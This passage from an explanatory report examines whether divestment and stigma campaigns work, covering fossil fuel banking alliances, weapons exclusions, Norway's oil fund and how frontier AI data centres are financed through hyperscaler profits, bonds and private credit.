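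The rules may tighten further. As of June 2026, SEC staff were preparing changes to rule 14a-8 that were unlikely to take effect before the 2027 season. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has suggested that companies might be able to exclude all non-binding proposals under state law. Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, wants to require investors who file proposals to have a meaningful financial stake. A December 2025 executive order also required the SEC to review its rules for proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote.

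These changes would still allow a campaign like Engine No. 1's, because the fund ran its own candidates for the board instead of filing a proposal. But it held 0.02 per cent of the shares and could not have won without the support of large managers such as BlackRock, which now have more reason to avoid a fight with a company's board.

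## Can stigma achieve what withdrawn money does not?

Many campaigners could accept most of the evidence against divestment and carry on, because they mainly want to make a harmful industry a pariah that governments can regulate more easily. When Bill McKibben's group 350.org launched its fossil fuel campaign in 2012, its stated goal was to "revoke the social license" of the industry, meaning the public's willingness to let it operate, though it also hoped to lower share prices. Gunningham (2018), in *Mobilising civil society*, describes investors as the movement's apparent target and the fossil fuel industry as its real one. A University of Cambridge report presents both the case for stigmatising the industry and the objection that divestment is a "hollow gesture" that distracts from more effective action.

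The stigma argument is appealing because laws can cut emissions much more than banks can. Laws that cut coal power's emissions by a tenth would prevent about 7 gigatons of emissions over seven years, compared with the 0.62 gigatons that Green and Vallee credit to banks' coal policies. A campaign that raised the chance of such laws by 9 percentage points would therefore prevent as much, on average, as all the bank policies.

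Nobody can observe a 9-point rise in the chance that a law passes, so researchers have to look for evidence of each link between the campaign and the law.

| Link | What would show that it holds |
|---|---|
| The campaign changes public debate | New arguments spread because of the campaign, and would not have spread without it |
| It recruits activists | People who join do more political work afterwards than similar people who had no campaign to join |
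| Politicians become more willing to act | Voters' views shift, or legislators start refusing the industry's donations and voting against it |
| Governments pass restrictive laws | Laws follow campaigns more often than they follow similar problems without one |

### Changing the debate

The best study of the first link is by Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who used text analysis software on 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They were looking for a "radical flank effect", in which extreme activists make moderate ones seem reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in 1984 in his work on the civil rights movement, where Malcolm X made Martin Luther King's message look moderate to white Americans. The effect is negative when the public judges a whole movement by its most extreme members.

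In The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment*, Schifeling and Hoffman report that divestment grew rapidly as a topic and that once-marginal ideas such as a carbon tax gained ground. McKibben's moral attack also turned into a financial argument about "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. Business magazines took up the idea, followed by insurers and the governor of the Bank of England. Naomi Klein's more radical attack on capitalism had much less influence.

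The study shows that these ideas spread during the campaign, but not that the campaign caused them to spread. The think tank Carbon Tracker published its analysis of "unburnable carbon" in 2011, and McKibben drew on it for his 2012 article. Governments were also preparing for the 2015 Paris climate conference. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman said that few journalists had been writing about stranded assets or cap-and-trade before McKibben. That is hard to believe of cap-and-trade, which the US House had voted for in 2009 after a long public fight.

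Stigma might also reach companies through the stock market. *Voice Through Divestment* (2023) used Twitter data to find divestment pledges that went viral, and concluded that they lowered the share prices of all high-carbon companies, including those whose shares nobody had sold. If so, a pledge can matter far more than the sale. But part of the study's evidence is a rise in the carbon premium when the pledges were spreading fastest, and economists disagree about whether that premium exists. The study also argues that companies' net-zero commitments later turned divestment from a moral statement into a way to manage risk.

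### Voters and recruits

A change in news coverage does not necessarily change what voters want. Schwartz and colleagues (2024) tested this in four survey experiments with nearly 4,000 people in the United States, India and South Africa. In three of them, participants read a realistic news story about 1,000 organisations considering whether to divest from fossil fuels. Versions of the story differed in whether the organisations chose to divest, how much divesting would cost and how diverse the organisations were. In the fourth experiment, some Americans watched a real 350.org video instead.

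Reading about divestment did not significantly increase support for climate policies in any of the experiments, even when divesting was costly or a wider range of organisations took part. Participants had taken in what they read, since those who read that the organisations divested were more likely to believe that divestment was becoming common.

One article or video is a poor substitute for years of campaigning, and most people already had firm opinions about climate change. Schwartz and colleagues accept that a campaign might do more where opinions are less settled. It might also work indirectly, by creating activists who organise protests that change minds.

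Evidence on recruitment comes mostly from the activists themselves. *Persuasion Strategies*, a dissertation on Canadian campus campaigns from 2012 to 2020, describes developing a new generation of climate activists as one of the movement's aims. It relies partly on interviews with organisers. Organisers can describe how a campaign affected them, but students who volunteer to run one would probably have been politically active anyway. A better test would compare similar students from universities with and without campaigns, following them for several years after they graduate.

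### From stigma to law

Ansar and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence on the last link. They studied earlier divestment campaigns, including those over tobacco and South Africa, and found that restrictive laws followed in almost every case. But people tend to study the campaigns that became famous, and an industry the public already dislikes is likely to attract both divestment and regulation. Some tobacco regulation also came before divestment. Congress voted in 1970 to ban cigarette advertising on television and radio, a decade or more before health organisations began selling their tobacco shares.

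In *How Effective Is the Fossil-Fuel Divestment Movement?*, the broadest review of the movement, Pereira, Pauw and Höffken systematically reviewed 69 peer-reviewed articles and found no agreed definition of effectiveness. The articles discuss it under six themes: erosion of the industry's social licence, the framing of the debate, empowerment, financial consequences, public awareness and legal mechanisms. The movement's goals also vary and shift, and many are beyond its direct control, so researchers can call it a success or a failure depending on which goal they pick.

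Pereira and colleagues sort these effects into three levels: changing the public narrative, setting the political agenda and challenging the norms of institutions. They argue that the movement should add a fourth, restrictive legislation. The stigma argument depends on this step, which they treat as a goal still to be reached. They count 1,731 divestment commitments, but note that global emissions are still rising and that the industry's reputation has recovered amid geopolitical instability and renewed climate denial. In another review, Plantinga (2024) concludes that divestment has had very limited effects on companies' finances and on the environment.

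### Cluster munitions

Campaigns against weapons are the closest precedent for stigmatising a dangerous technology. The most successful recent campaign targeted cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing, and these can kill civilians years later.

In 2008 governments agreed a convention that bans countries from using, making, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, and from helping anyone else to do so. Several countries treat investing in a manufacturer as a form of help and have banned it. Some financial exclusions came before the convention. Norway's oil fund dropped several manufacturers in 2005, and Belgium banned financing them in 2007. Norway's government then led the negotiations for the convention. The exclusions may have helped bring it about, but the same humanitarian concern motivated both.

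Some manufacturers stopped making cluster munitions even though their governments never joined the treaty banning them. Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made them, and the American company Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop. Textron blamed weak orders and difficulty getting US approval for foreign sales. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after civilian deaths in Yemen. Stigma seems to have affected Textron mainly through its customers and its government, as campaigners hope it will, rather than through a shortage of money.

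Other production moved to a different company. In 2020 the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha, which many European investors had excluded, separated its cluster munitions business into another company. This made Hanwha easier to invest in but did not eliminate the weapons. The treaty also has not stopped countries outside it from using cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both fired them since 2022, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

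### Nuclear weapons

The equivalent campaign against nuclear weapons, Don't Bank on the Bomb, faces a much harder target. The latest edition of its report, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), lists 301 financial institutions with significant links to 25 nuclear weapons manufacturers, up from 260 institutions in the previous edition.

| Edition's financial data | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
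|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds held | $461 billion | $477 billion | $514 billion | $709 billion |
| Loans and underwriting | $286 billion | $276 billion | $270 billion | $300 billion |

The $195 billion jump in the first row in the latest edition probably reflects higher share prices more than new money for the companies. The second row covers loans and underwriting, in which banks arrange the sale of new shares and bonds. That total was only 5 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2022. Both rows cover whole companies, including Boeing and Airbus, which earn much of their revenue from passenger aircraft. Muñoz and Snyder count everything because a company that receives a loan for aircraft can spend its other money on missiles.

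Campaigners' pressure seemed to work for a time after the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021. By the 2024 edition, the number of institutions with significant links to the industry had fallen by a quarter, according to Muñoz in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*.

The treaty cannot have started the exclusions, because Norway's fund began excluding nuclear weapons manufacturers in 2006 and Norway has never joined. It may have encouraged more of them. Muñoz and Snyder found financiers in 23 countries, of which only South Africa has joined the treaty, but that may only be because countries with large investments in the industry are less willing to sign. The exclusions are even less likely to have produced the treaty, since most of the governments that supported it had no nuclear weapons industry to protect. As with cluster munitions, campaigners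 were pressing governments and investors at the same time.

The number of financiers has risen by about 15 per cent, even though more than half of the world's countries have now signed or joined the treaty. The Standard's *Investments in nuclear weapons production surge* reports that this rise reversed years of decline. The reversal weakens the case that the treaty caused most of the earlier decline.

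The manufacturers don't appear short of business either. Honeywell has outstanding nuclear weapons contracts potentially worth $75 billion or more, General Dynamics at least $28 billion and Northrop Grumman at least $16 billion. Their customers are the governments that would have to ban the weapons. Stigma is supposed to lead to regulation, but a government that wants more warheads has little reason to regulate the companies that build them. In March 2026, France announced that it would enlarge its nuclear arsenal for the first time since 1992.

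### When the stigma fades

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made arms companies respectable again in much of Europe. The Swedish bank SEB had barred its funds from investing in them only the year before, but it quickly reopened several funds to defence shares. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors relaxed its limits on military holdings, including some connected with nuclear weapons.

A survey by the investment bank Jefferies suggests that such changes are common. Bloomberg's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026) reports that many fund managers have loosened their defence policies in recent years, and 34 per cent now allow investments in nuclear weapons. Another 38 per cent still refuse to hold companies that make them, so the stigma has weakened but not disappeared.

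These weapons are as deadly as they were in 2021, but investors changed their minds about them because voters and governments became more afraid of being defenceless. An investor can cancel an exclusion at its next board meeting, whereas a coal plant that closes under pressure rarely reopens.

### Norway's fund and the technology giants

Norway's $2.1 trillion oil fund was the model for many ethical investors. Under guidelines parliament set in 2004, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank, the central bank, decided. In 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because Israeli authorities were using the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*.

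On 4 November 2025 parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend these exclusions, with many of its 169 members absent, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). In The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025), the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, explained that the council had been planning to look at technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. The government feared having to sell them because of their work for Israel.

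The official documents are less explicit. According to the Norwegian government's letter on the temporary rules, *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, Parliament's resolution requires the fund to remain broadly diversified and seek the highest return at an acceptable risk. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision* (2025) mentions the worst security situation since the Second World War and the blurring line between civilian and military technology, but names no technology company. But Stoltenberg said elsewhere, according to IPE, that AI had become central to modern warfare and that a UN investigator had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in her report on the occupied Palestinian territories.

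The size of the fund's holdings explains much of the government's concern. Suppose coal companies make up 0.2 per cent of a $2.1 trillion fund and return 10 percentage points more than the rest of the fund in one year. Excluding them would cost the fund about $420 million. If three technology companies made up 8 per cent and did equally well, excluding them would cost about $17 billion. An investor can therefore afford to stigmatize a small industry by excluding it far more easily than an industry that drives the whole market's returns.

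The American reaction to the sale of Caterpillar also complicates the claim that divestment is an empty gesture, because it shows that a foreign government noticed the sale. But the reaction put pressure on Norway to stop excluding companies, whereas the stigma argument predicts pressure on the company to change. Norway's fund is especially exposed to this pressure because it belongs to a state. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warns that other countries may see the fund's decisions as Norwegian foreign policy.

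During the suspension, the council still monitors companies and passes its concerns to Norges Bank, which can talk to the companies, vote its shares or, within its investment mandate, sell them. On 15 October 2026, a committee reviewing the rules proposed that the bank should normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and that the council should stop recommending which of these the bank should do, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee would also allow economic considerations to outweigh ethical ones.

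The committee would keep the ban on nuclear weapons manufacturers but exempt those in the United States, Britain and France, Norway's nuclear-armed allies. Several companies the fund now excludes could then return to its portfolio. Norges Bank would still publish a list of the companies it excludes, with its reasons, so an exclusion would carry as much public shame as before. But a company the bank tries to persuade first may never appear on that list.

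## Why did the climate alliances of banks and investors fall apart?

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the world's largest climate alliance of banks, voted to shut itself down a month before Norway's parliament suspended the exclusions of the country's oil fund. Sastry and colleagues found that the alliance's European members lent to polluters much as other banks did, so it is odd that members gave up a promise that had constrained them so little.

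### What the banks promised

Mark Carney, by then a UN envoy on climate finance, launched an umbrella group for financial firms' climate pledges on 21 April 2021. The banking alliance began the same day with 43 banks from 23 countries and combined assets of $28.5 trillion, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2021). The programme's finance arm, UNEP FI, hosted the alliance and published its terms.

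| Deadline | What a member had to do |
|---|---|
| 18 months after joining | Set emissions targets for 2030 and 2050, starting with the most polluting industries it finances |
| 36 months after joining | Set targets for all or most of nine industries, including coal, oil and gas, power, cement and steel |
| Every year | Publish the emissions it finances |

None of this obliged a bank to turn away a customer. UNEP FI acknowledged that the alliance did not demand the immediate divestment from fossil fuels that some campaigners wanted. The campaign group BankTrack complained that banks had given themselves "a leisurely 18 months" to set targets and had not promised to start cutting fossil fuel finance in the meantime. The easy terms may have helped the alliance grow. Near the alliance's peak, UNEP FI listed 145 banks in 44 countries with $74 trillion of assets, 41 per cent of the world total.

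### Ten months of departures

Between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration in January, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase left the alliance. Canada's six largest banks had also left by the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025), and Japanese banks left too. In April the alliance stopped requiring members to aim for 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition" (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). The remaining members voted to replace the alliance with voluntary guidance, and it closed on 3 October 2025.

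Fund managers had a similar group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, with more than 325 members at its peak in 2024. It suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it also removed its commitment statement, its list of members and their targets from its website. Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported that in October the group stopped asking members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050. It relaunched on 25 February 2026 with more than 250 managers, including fewer American firms than before. Members now set their own targets and report on them each year.

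### The antitrust case

Three weeks after the election, eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states accused the three managers of using their shares in competing coal companies to make all the companies produce less coal.

To see why this might be illegal, suppose two mining companies each sell 10 million tons of coal a year at $50 a ton, for $500 million. If both cut output by a tenth and the price rises to $58, each takes in $522 million while selling less coal, and power stations and their customers pay the higher price. Competitors cannot legally agree to do this, and the states argue that their shareholders cannot legally arrange it for them. The states say the benefit to the climate is no defence.

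The states rely on two laws. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. The Clayton Act bans buying shares when doing so may substantially reduce competition, but exempts passive investors. On 1 August 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, he pointed to the managers' votes against coal company directors over weak climate disclosure and to their membership of climate groups, including Net Zero Asset Managers and Climate Action 100+. He decided only that the alleged conduct could break the law, and has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

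The two sides also disagree about whether the pressure worked. The states claim that it cut coal output and raised prices between 2019 and 2022. BlackRock replies that output fell because demand from power stations fell (Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*). If the states prove their case, they will have produced some of the best evidence yet that shareholders can make companies pollute less. Researchers studying engagement have struggled to find such evidence.

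Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, a small sum for one of the world's largest fund managers, but the other terms are severe. For five years, Vanguard may not urge any company to reduce its carbon emissions or join a group that requires climate commitments. It also may not threaten to sell a company's shares to change what the company does.

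BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the suit, which State Street called "baseless and without merit", according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). In May 2026 the two firms were still asking the judge to throw out part of it, arguing that their investments were too remotely linked to household electricity prices. Texas has since elected a new attorney general and a new governor, which Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* calls a "historic blue shift". The new attorney general could reconsider Texas's part in the case, but the other states could continue without Texas.

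The suit does not name any banks, but some American lawmakers had alleged that membership of the banking alliance also broke antitrust law, as Insurance Journal (2025) noted when the alliance closed. Banks' lawyers would have had good reason to worry once the states began using membership of a similar group as evidence. The timing of the American departures fits well with both fear of being sued and fear of the new administration. Because the lawsuit and the election came so close together, it is hard to say which mattered more.

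### Laws that punish refusal

Texas passed a law in 2021 that barred state bodies from contracting with companies that boycott fossil fuels. BlackRock spent several years on the resulting blacklist. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the firm returned to favour while investing in data centres and gas power plants in the state. In May 2026 BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, appeared with the governor to announce a $30 million gift to train electricians.

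The law was also costly for Texas. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2022), by the economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov, examines it together with a similar law that protects gun companies. Five of the largest firms that arranged bond sales for Texan towns and school districts left the market. The paper estimates that public borrowers would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest, or roughly 1 to 1.7 per cent of the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. The borrowers that had relied most on the departing firms faced higher costs, and fewer firms bid for their bonds.

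The Texan bonds are also evidence about replacement, the second step of the four-step test. Many firms can sell a school district's bonds, but losing five large firms still made borrowing more expensive. Coal companies also had trouble replacing banks that adopted exit policies.

But the boycott law is a poor explanation for the end of the alliance. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo joined in October 2021, after Texas had passed the law, and stayed for three years, so the law alone was not enough to keep them out.

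On 7 August 2025, seven months after the large American banks left the alliance, President Trump signed an order telling regulators to identify and punish banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business activities. Coal mining is lawful, so regulators might punish a bank for a strict coal policy. The order also told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk to supervise, though that is the damage most campaigns threaten. The order can't be the reason the banks left, but it makes them less likely to return and may have encouraged them to weaken their own policies.

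### Higher profits and approaching deadlines

Another explanation is that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised oil and gas prices and made fossil fuel companies more profitable, so banks had more to gain by keeping them as customers. Yet the largest banks' fossil fuel financing fell in 2022 and again in 2023. High profits can make a company a more attractive customer while also reducing its need to borrow.

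The profits explanation works better for liquefied natural gas, which needs export terminals costing billions of dollars. Venture Global, an American exporter, received $32.9 billion in bank financing in 2025, up from $4.5 billion the year before. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), an annual report by the Rainforest Action Network and other campaign groups, links the company's windfalls to the wars in Ukraine and Iran. A bank that refused to finance any new terminals would have missed this business, and only five of the 65 largest banks had such a policy.

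The alliance's deadlines were also approaching. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had until October 2024 to set targets for most of the nine industries, and they left within about three months of that date. Their 2030 targets were getting closer too. A bank that promised in 2020 to cut the emissions it finances by 30 per cent by 2030 would need to cut 3 percentage points a year at an even pace. If it had made no progress by 2025, it would need to cut 6 points a year, and might have to start refusing customers.

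The banks' actions after leaving give this explanation some support. A bank that disliked only the legal risk of membership could have left and kept its targets. Wells Fargo dropped its 2030 and 2050 targets in February 2025. Royal Bank of Canada and Scotiabank dropped their 2030 targets, and Scotiabank also dropped its 2050 target. Citigroup, however, says it still intends to reach net zero by 2050. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after the alliance had relaxed its rules, so strict rules probably did not drive them out.

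Political and legal risk in the United States therefore seems the best explanation for the first departures, with the approaching targets as an extra reason to leave. The later departures had more to do with the earlier ones. When members held two-fifths of the world's banking assets, a bank outside the alliance seemed to be lagging behind. Once the largest banks had left, the remaining members stood out more and would have fewer banks alongside them if politicians attacked.

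### Fossil fuel lending today

The 65 largest banks committed $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, nearly 8 per cent more than in 2024. Banking on Climate Chaos suggests that weaker bank policies contributed to the increase, but acknowledges that it has not established the cause. Its figures show that the rise began before the alliance broke up.

| Fossil fuel financing, $ billion | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
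|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 largest banks | 906 | 804 | 727 | 843 | 906 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 60.1 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 51.7 | 58.2 |
| Citigroup | 47.6 | 39.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 | 45.3 |
| Barclays | 22.1 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| BMO | 18.8 | 20.7 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 15.4 |

Membership in the alliance was evidently a very poor guide to how much a bank would lend. The total rose by $116 billion in 2024, when the American banks were members until the last weeks of the year, and by only $64 billion in 2025. Citigroup increased its financing by 44 per cent and Barclays by 49 per cent in 2024, while both were members. The Canadian bank BMO left in January 2025 and then cut its financing by a fifth, even though it also weakened its oil and gas policy.

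The 2025 total is also no higher than the 2021 total, and it is lower after adjusting for inflation. Twenty-six of the 65 banks, many of them European, cut their financing in 2025, and France's La Banque Postale provided none.

Written policies have weakened more clearly. By May 2026, 34 of the 65 banks had any oil and gas policy. Twelve of the 15 North American banks scored zero on the campaigners' scale, meaning they place no effective limit on oil and gas. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, BMO and Royal Bank of Canada removed specific restrictions during the previous year, and most of them had earlier refused to finance Arctic drilling.

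Some banks have weakened even their coal policies. The number of banks with a coal policy fell from 46 to 44, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs replaced their coal exclusions with case-by-case reviews. Financing for companies expanding coal mining rose by 77 per cent in 2025, according to DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surged to $906 Billion in 2025* (2026). Chinese banks, which were never central to the alliance, provide most of that financing.

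### What the $906 billion counts

The figure covers underwriting as well as lending. When a bank underwrites a bond or share sale, other investors usually provide the money, so the figure is not the amount that banks themselves lent for drilling wells.

The total also measures new commitments each year, whether or not the company uses them. If the hypothetical mining company renewed a $200 million credit line that it never used, the total would rise by $200 million. For a company with several businesses, the campaigners count only the fossil fuel part. A power company that gets 40 per cent of its business from fossil fuels and borrows $1 billion adds $400 million to the total.

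They also report $508 billion for expansion, a rise of 27 per cent. This covers financing for companies that plan to expand, and some of it will pay for their existing operations.

Other features make the total too low. It leaves out most loans that a single bank makes on its own, because the databases rarely record them, and it excludes private credit funds. Where the records don't show how much each bank contributed, the campaigners estimate it from the bank's fees or its role in the deal.

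JPMorgan says its own data reflect its activities "more comprehensively and accurately than estimates by third parties". The campaigners reply that they let every bank check its figures before publication. Both could be right, because a bank may agree that it took part in a deal but object to how much of the deal the campaigners assign to it. The estimates are more reliable for trends across many banks than for the exact amount any one bank provided.

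### Why it is hard to refuse together

Suppose ten banks each lend the mining company $50 million and each earns $500,000 a year from the loan. A bank that refuses to renew loses that $500,000 a year, and the other nine can replace its money by lending about $5.6 million more each, so the mine stays open. If all ten refused, the mine might close, but each bank would still prefer to be the one that kept lending while the others stopped.

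Changes in market share fit this pattern. Among nearly 2,000 banks, EU banks' share of fossil fuel financing fell from 12 per cent in 2021 to 11.1 per cent in 2025, while American banks' share rose from 28.3 to 32.2 per cent. American banks' share might have risen anyway, because many of the new gas terminals are in the United States.

An agreement would solve the ten banks' problem if it punished banks that broke it. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance couldn't do this, because any bank could leave whenever it liked. A tougher alliance, in which members promised to refuse the same customers and paid a penalty for lending to them, would probably have reduced lending more. But the shared promise and the penalty would also have made the alliance look much more like a cartel and increased the risk of a lawsuit.

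Banks can try to avoid this by acting separately, and many adopted their coal policies that way. Under American antitrust law, similar behaviour alone does not normally prove an agreement, so courts look for further evidence. The judge in the Texas case counted the fund managers' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as part of that evidence. If other courts follow him, a campaign that wins over many banks with the same moral argument could make those banks easier to sue.

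A bank that adopts a policy on its own can also drop it without anyone's permission, as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs did with their coal exclusions. Other banks' policies gave them no reason to keep theirs. A legal limit on lending would be harder to abandon, and because it would apply to all ten of the mining company's banks, none would lose the business to another by obeying it.

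## Who pays for frontier AI, and who could refuse?

Coal companies struggled to replace the banks that stopped lending to them. The companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) have more sources of funding, and until recently the largest of them hardly needed outside money. In 2026 their spending outgrew the cash their businesses produce, and they began to borrow heavily.

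Most of the money goes into data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for chips and other computing equipment. The biggest spenders are five hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Developers such as Anthropic rent computing power from companies like these, so a loan to a hyperscaler may also pay for another company's AI.

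### The hyperscalers' own profits

The five companies' capital spending (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed their combined operating cash flow (the cash from their ordinary business) for the first time. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

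Several of the five companies now spend more cash than they generate. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon generated $42.4 billion in cash from its business in the quarter to September and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion. The Next Web reported in October that Meta's had also turned negative, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited projections that all five companies would have negative free cash flow in 2027.

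The five companies still pay for most of the building out of profits. They sold between $228 billion and $296 billion of bonds in 2026, according to one estimate in *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Even if they spent all of that on data centres, it would cover at most 37 per cent of $800 billion. The rest comes mainly from advertisers, shoppers and cloud customers, and no financier can withhold it. If all lenders refused, the companies could build more slowly and draw on their reserves. Alphabet had $126.8 billion in cash and $46.5 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

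But they may find it hard to slow down because they have already promised to spend so much. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* counted the commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in July. By late October the same outlet put the total for those four and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years. A hyperscaler that lost its lenders would still owe these payments. It would probably cut new projects first, so a refusal to lend in 2027 would mostly affect data centres planned for later years.

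### Bonds and bank loans

Borrowers worldwide issued $599 billion of AI-related debt between January and late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). The US Federal Reserve counts more than $680 billion by October. According to EconoTimes, the two figures use different definitions, so neither is a subset of the other.

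Most of the borrowers have investment-grade ratings, which means rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. AI computing now accounts for about 31 per cent of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

A bond buyer who refuses is easy to replace. Governments, banks and companies worldwide had sold $6.61 trillion of bonds in 2026 by late October, including nearly $368 billion from hyperscalers and data-centre developers, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). If the buyers of a tenth of the AI bonds had refused, other investors would have had to spend about $37 billion more, or 0.6 per cent of total bond sales in that period. Insurers, pension funds and foreign investors could have bought the bonds,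 and funds that track a bond index buy more or less automatically.

If investors refused to fund AI, Oracle would be affected sooner than the others. Its capital spending reached 174 per cent of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, and its credit rating is one notch above junk, according to The Next Web (2026). Many funds cannot buy junk bonds, so a downgrade would stop them from buying Oracle's. Oracle planned to raise between $45 billion and $50 billion to keep building, and bond investors have already begun to charge it more to borrow.

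Banks also lend directly, besides arranging bond sales. ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that in the autumn Amazon announced an $80 billion credit line, which is a promise from lenders to provide money on request. Credit lines of this size normally come from a group of banks, so if one refused to renew, the others could take over its share. Amazon could also sell more bonds.

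### Private credit and borrowed reputations

Hyperscalers also rent data centres that other companies build with borrowed money. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) found that the five had committed about $1.09 trillion to leases that had not yet begun. A developer with a weak credit rating can show lenders such a lease as evidence that it can repay them. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) explains that this lets construction begin before the hyperscaler has paid anything or recorded a debt.

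Much of the lending comes from private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it to companies without going through a bank or the public bond market. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of this debt. Banks are involved indirectly, by providing funding lines to the vehicles that borrow, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. BIS calls the whole arrangement "shadow borrowing".

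A bank's policy against lending for AI data centres would be easy to get around, because the bank could still lend to a private credit fund that finances them. Coal policies had a similar loophole when they didn't cover general loans to mining companies. To close the AI loophole, a bank would have to ask what its fund clients do with the money.

Private credit funds can also replace a bank that leaves. Blue Owl, a private credit firm, took the largest part in the best-documented deal of this kind.

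### Following one data centre: Meta's Hyperion

Meta is building Hyperion, a 4-million-square-foot AI campus, in rural Louisiana. By May 2026 roughly a dozen American AI campuses of a gigawatt or more were under construction, and Hyperion was the only one for which a rating agency had published a full credit opinion, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated*.

| Party | Part in the deal |
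|---|---|
| Meta | Owns 20 per cent, will rent the whole campus and guarantees part of its value |
| Funds managed by Blue Owl | Own 80 per cent |
| Beignet and Laidley, companies set up for the deal | Beignet sold the bonds and Laidley will own the campus |
| PIMCO, BlackRock and other investors | Bought the bonds |
| Morgan Stanley | Arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity |

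The amounts come from Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025). Debt makes up more than nine-tenths of the total. Lenders would normally accept a much smaller share for a building whose only tenant could leave after four years, but they agreed to this one because of what Meta promised.

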